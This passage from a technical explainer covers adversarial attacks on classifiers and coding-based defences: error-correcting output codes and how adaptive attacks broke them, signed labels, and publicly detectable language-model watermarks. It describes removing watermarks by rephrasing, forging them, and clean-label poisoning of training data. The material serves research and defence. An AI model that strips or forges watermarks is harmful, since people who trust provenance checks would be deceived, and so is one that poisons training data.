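symbols. The adversary needs no knowledge of how the classifier works. It only has to query the classifier, look up correct labels and draw fresh inputs.

The adversary goes through the input one symbol at a time. At each step, it tries many random completions of the input to estimate the chance that the classifier will be wrong. If it finds a value for the next symbol that raises this chance by at least a small amount τ, it writes that value. If the existing symbol would lower the chance by τ or more, the adversary replaces it with the best value found. Otherwise it leaves the symbol alone.

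Each change raises the chance of an error by about τ or more, and a probability cannot exceed 1, so the adversary makes at most about 1/τ changes. The symbols it leaves alone also move this chance, but by less than about τ each, and they do not lower it on average. Over n symbols, these random movements add up to only about τ√n. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody set τ somewhat below μ/√n, so the movements are unlikely to bring the chance down from its initial value μ to 0. After the last symbol nothing is random, so the chance must be either 0 or 1, and it is almost always 1.

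By this formula, raising the error from 1 to 99 per cent takes about 460√n changes, or 46 per cent of an input of a million symbols. If the classifier starts with an error of 10 per cent, the adversary needs to change less than 5 per cent of them. For inputs shorter than about 212,000 symbols and an initial error of 1 per cent, the formula allows more changes than there are symbols, so it gives no useful bound. The bound on the running time also grows with the twelfth power of n. The theorem rules out a general defence based on computational hardness for such data, but does not provide a practical attack on small images.

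Mahloujifar and Mahmoody count an attack as successful if the classifier is wrong about the altered input, whose correct label may differ from the original input's. They note that their technique also produces attacks that change the classifier's prediction.

This result does not apply to the signed tasks because the symbols of a codeword depend on each other, which makes error correction possible. The attack also requires a classifier that makes some errors on unaltered inputs, and the 2022 classifier makes none.

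The theorem does not cover photographs either, since neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. Garg and colleagues point out that it does not cover other distributions, or other measures of change such as the largest change to any one pixel. It is therefore unknown whether a limit on computing time helps to protect image classifiers.

### The size of a signed label

Suppose a source does know the label and wants to attach it to an image with a signature. The earlier examples used short signatures, but real ones are longer. Ed25519, a widely used elliptic-curve scheme, has 64-byte signatures. An attacker with a large quantum computer could forge them in polynomial time and so add a competing valid entry. ML-DSA, a standard that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2024, is designed to resist quantum computers. Its smallest version, ML-DSA-44, has 2,420-byte signatures.

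The table assumes two-byte symbols, a one-symbol label and a rate of 1/9. At that rate, the adversary may change up to two-thirds as many symbols as the signed label's codeword contains. The table leaves out the seed, selector and masked copy of the 2022 task.

| | Ed25519 | ML-DSA-44 |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | 64 bytes | 2,420 bytes |
| Verification key | 32 bytes | 1,312 bytes |
| Codeword for the label and signature | 594 bytes | 21,798 bytes |
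| Codeword for the key | 828 bytes | 30,380 bytes |
| Total | 1,422 bytes | 52,178 bytes |
| Adversary's budget | 198 symbols | 7,266 symbols |

An image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, takes 3,072 bytes uncompressed. The Ed25519 version would add almost half that, and the ML-DSA version would be 17 times as large as the image. For a three-megabyte photograph, even the ML-DSA version would add less than 2 per cent.

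For large files, the adversary's budget affects the length of the codewords more than the signature does. The key's codeword must be more than twice as long as the budget, and the signed label's codeword must be longer than the budget. If the adversary may change 1 per cent of the file, at least 3 per cent of the file must be these codewords.

Storing the verification key in the classifier would avoid the larger codeword, but if the key is reused, an adversary can copy a signed label from one photograph to another. Signing the label together with the photograph would prevent this, but the classifier receives an altered photograph, so it cannot check a signature on the original.

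### Encoding the photograph instead

A source can avoid this problem by encoding the photograph itself, which does not require the label. For example, a camera could use the scheme of Micali and colleagues with each picture as the message. The receiver would then give the recovered picture to any ordinary classifier, even one that is not robust.

Suppose the photograph takes three megabytes and the adversary may change 10 per cent of the symbols in the encoded file. List decoding to the Johnson radius requires a rate of 0.81 and a file of about 3.70 megabytes. Unique decoding requires a rate of 0.8 and a file of 3.75 megabytes, but it needs no signature, so the list decoder saves very little. If the adversary may change half the symbols, unique decoding is impossible, and the list-decodable file takes about 12 megabytes.

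Signing and encoding a picture in the camera protects it only between the camera and the classifier. If someone puts a sticker on a road sign, the camera will sign and encode a picture that already includes the sticker. Recovery also requires the adversary to leave enough symbols unchanged. Faint noise across the whole file can exceed any limit on changed symbols, even if nobody would notice it in the picture.

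### Error-correcting output codes

Another defence puts the code in the classifier's output and needs nothing from the data source. The designer gives each class a codeword of N bits and trains a network to predict those bits from the image. The classifier then chooses the class whose codeword best matches the prediction. Dietterich and Bakiri popularised these error-correcting output codes in the 1990s to improve ordinary accuracy.

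*Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness* (Verma and Swami, 2019) proposed using error-correcting codes to defend classifiers against adversarial inputs. Most classifiers have one output per class and learn to produce 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Any two of these "one-hot" codewords differ in only two positions. Verma and Swami instead used Hadamard codes, in which any two codewords differ in exactly half their bits. For ten classes and 16-bit codewords, this distance is 8, the largest possible.

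The decoder uses the strength of each prediction rather than rounding it to a bit. Each output is a number between −1 and 1, and each class has a codeword made of −1s and 1s. To score a class, the decoder multiplies each output by the matching entry of the class's codeword and adds up the results, setting negative totals to zero. The class's probability is its total divided by the sum of all the totals. Unlike an ordinary classifier, which has high confidence almost everywhere, this one has low confidence over a large range of outputs, so an adversary has to push several outputs in the right directions to get a confident wrong answer.

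Verma and Swami also split the bits among separate networks, because a single network's errors tend to occur together. The table gives the accuracy they measured under projected gradient descent, an attack that repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the classifier's error while limiting the change to each pixel. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits.

| Code | Networks | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
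|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot, standard decoder | 1 | 8.2% | 7.0% |
| Hadamard, 16 bits | 1 | 42.1% | 9.9% |
| One-hot, new decoder | 2 | 38.2% | 10.0% |
| Hadamard, 16 bits | 4 | 92.9% | 51.5% |
| Hadamard, 64 bits | 4 | – | 60.1% |
| One-hot, trained on adversarial examples | 1 | 92.5% | 47.0% |

On CIFAR-10, neither the longer distance nor the separate networks helped much alone. Together they outperformed the adversarially trained model, which had about 14 times as many parameters as the 64-bit version. Accuracy on unaltered images did not fall.

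These figures measure the defence against existing attacks. Verma and Swami argued that it was robust and did not merely hide the information that such attacks use, since accuracy fell towards zero as they allowed larger changes to the input. A year later, Florian Tramèr and co-authors re-examined it in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) to see whether it would hold up better than another defence combining several models, which they had already broken. According to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), they changed the quantity that projected gradient descent maximises, and the defence was significantly less robust against this attack. The accuracies in the table therefore overstate its robustness.

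*Error-Correcting Output Codes with Ensemble Diversity for Robust Learning in Neural Networks* (2019) trains all the bit predictors jointly and reports improvements over Verma and Swami of up to 14.8 percentage points on MNIST and 17.4 on CIFAR-10. *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes* (2023) finds that output codes withstand tailored attacks better when the predictors are independent and the codewords are far apart. *Contrastive ECOC* (2025) learns the output code itself.

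### Why the output code gives no guarantee

A code with distance 8 can correct any three wrong bits. In the 2022 task, a guarantee like this directly limits the adversary, because changing three symbols of the input changes at most three symbols of the codeword. With an output code, however, the network computes every bit from the same pixels, so changing a few pixels can flip all 16 bits.

Suppose each bit is wrong on 5 per cent of images. Four or more of the 16 bits would be wrong on only 0.7 per cent of images if the errors were independent, but on 5 per cent if the bits always failed together. An adversary can search for a change to an image that makes the bits fail together. Verma and Swami explain that common attacks do this without being designed to, because the classifier's error usually rises fastest in directions that affect several outputs at once.

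Separate networks reduce the problem but do not remove it. In the Hadamard models with four networks, each network predicts a quarter of the bits, which is exactly half the code's minimum distance. Unique decoding is guaranteed only for fewer errors than that, so an adversary can exceed the limit by making a single network get all its bits wrong. Longer codewords do not help, because the number of bits per network grows in proportion to the minimum distance.

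A guarantee would need a limit on how strongly the outputs can react to the pixels. For a small change δx to the image, the change in the network's raw outputs is approximately

δz ≈ J δx,

where the matrix J records how fast each output changes with each pixel. A code with a larger distance forces the adversary to achieve a larger δz. This requires a larger δx only if J does not grow, and Verma and Swami support that assumption with measurements. A proof would have to bound J at every point the adversary could reach.

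List decoding could return several classes whose codewords are near the predicted bits, but the classifier would have no way to choose between them. It could not predict a valid signature to identify the correct class, because making one requires the signing key.

### Signatures hidden in text

Text from a language model is a more natural setting, since the model's provider controls the text before anyone can alter it. A watermark is a hidden signal that lets a detector recognise such text later. In most schemes, the detector needs the same secret key as the generator. All five authors of the 2022 paper worked with Jaiden Fairoze on a version that anyone can check. Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, hide a digital signature in the wording:

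1. The model writes an opening passage in the usual way.
2. The provider signs a hash of this passage, encodes the signature with an error-correcting code and masks the result so that its bits look random.
3. For each group of one or two bits, the model writes the next short block of text, and rewrites it until a hash of the block gives those bits.

The detector recomputes the hashes, removes the mask, decodes the signature and verifies it with the provider's public key. Nobody without the signing key can put a valid watermark on a new passage.

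The code mainly corrects errors that arise where the model cannot vary its text. After "The largest carnivore of the Cretaceous period was the Tyrannosaurus", the next word is almost certain to be "Rex". If that word gives the wrong bit, the model writes it anyway and the decoder corrects the error later. In experiments, Fairoze and colleagues embedded 328 bits without error correction, or 360 bits with enough redundancy to correct two such errors. This took about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in the compact settings and 2,000 in another.

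The same code gives little protection against editing. Each hash covers all the text since the signature began, so changing one early word randomizes the later bits. Changing the opening passage also invalidates the signature. Fairoze and colleagues guarantee detection only if a stretch about twice as long as one complete watermark survives unchanged, and say that an unrestricted adversary can easily remove the watermark. Their signature prevents false attribution, but an adversary can still leave the user without an answer, as in the first task in the 2019 paper.

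They use unique decoding. List decoding would suit a watermark in one respect, because the detector can get the verification key from the provider, so the text need not contain it. But edits would first need to have only local effects, as they do when each hash covers a few neighbouring words. Inserted and deleted words also cause problems because they shift everything after them, and Hamming distance counts each shifted symbol as an error. Fairoze and colleagues mention a public scheme from 2024 by Golowich and Moitra that withstands such edits, and call for versions that are more efficient in practice.

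*Watermarking Language Models with Error Correcting Codes* (2024) uses an error-correcting code to make its watermark robust. The method applies the code in a sliding window along the text and hides a statistical signal, with no digital signature to verify.

Longer signatures would make a signed watermark much harder to fit into a text. At the compact rate of 328 bits per 1,000 tokens, an Ed25519 signature needs about 1,600 tokens and an ML-DSA-44 signature about 59,000. Encoding either signature at a rate of 1/9 would require nine times as many tokens.

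Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026) report in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* that, as of October 2026, no cryptographic watermark was robust, fast and publicly verifiable at once. In their tests, rephrasing a text with another language model removed statistical watermarks in 70 to 95 per cent of cases, even when the attacker had no access to a detector. Rephrasing changes far more words than an attacker limited to corrupting a few symbols could change.

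Milis and colleagues propose a compromise that does without unforgeable signatures. The generator uses two keys, each for about half the tokens, and the provider publishes only one. Someone who uses the public detector to forge a watermark strengthens the public half of the signal but leaves the private half weak, and the provider can test for this imbalance. The researchers' strongest forgery method passed the watermark test on almost every text, but the imbalance test caught most of the forgeries. Like Langberg's private codes, this protection relies on a secret the adversary lacks.

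### List-decodable learning

The similar term "list-decodable learning" refers to a different problem, in which an adversary has corrupted most of the training data. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant studied it in 2017. In Mahloujifar and Mahmoody's summary, the learner returns a set of hypotheses, at least one of which is good.

The learner needs a list for much the same reason a decoder does. Suppose only 20 per cent of the data are genuine and the learner wants to estimate their average. The adversary can fill the other 80 per cent with four false data sets, each as large and plausible as the real one but with a different average. Nothing in the data shows which of the five is genuine, so the learner has to return all five averages.

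These lists contain estimates or whole models, while the decoder in the 2022 task lists possible messages for one altered input. The training data contain no codeword, and the estimates have no signatures to check. Charikar and colleagues consider using a small set of trusted examples to choose from the list.

Mahloujifar and Mahmoody also show that an adversary can do harm by corrupting a small fraction of a large training set. If a learner trained on m examples has some constant chance of misclassifying a particular input, a polynomial-time adversary can raise that chance to nearly 1 by replacing a number of examples proportional to √m. All the replacements have correct labels, so checking the labels would not reveal the attack.
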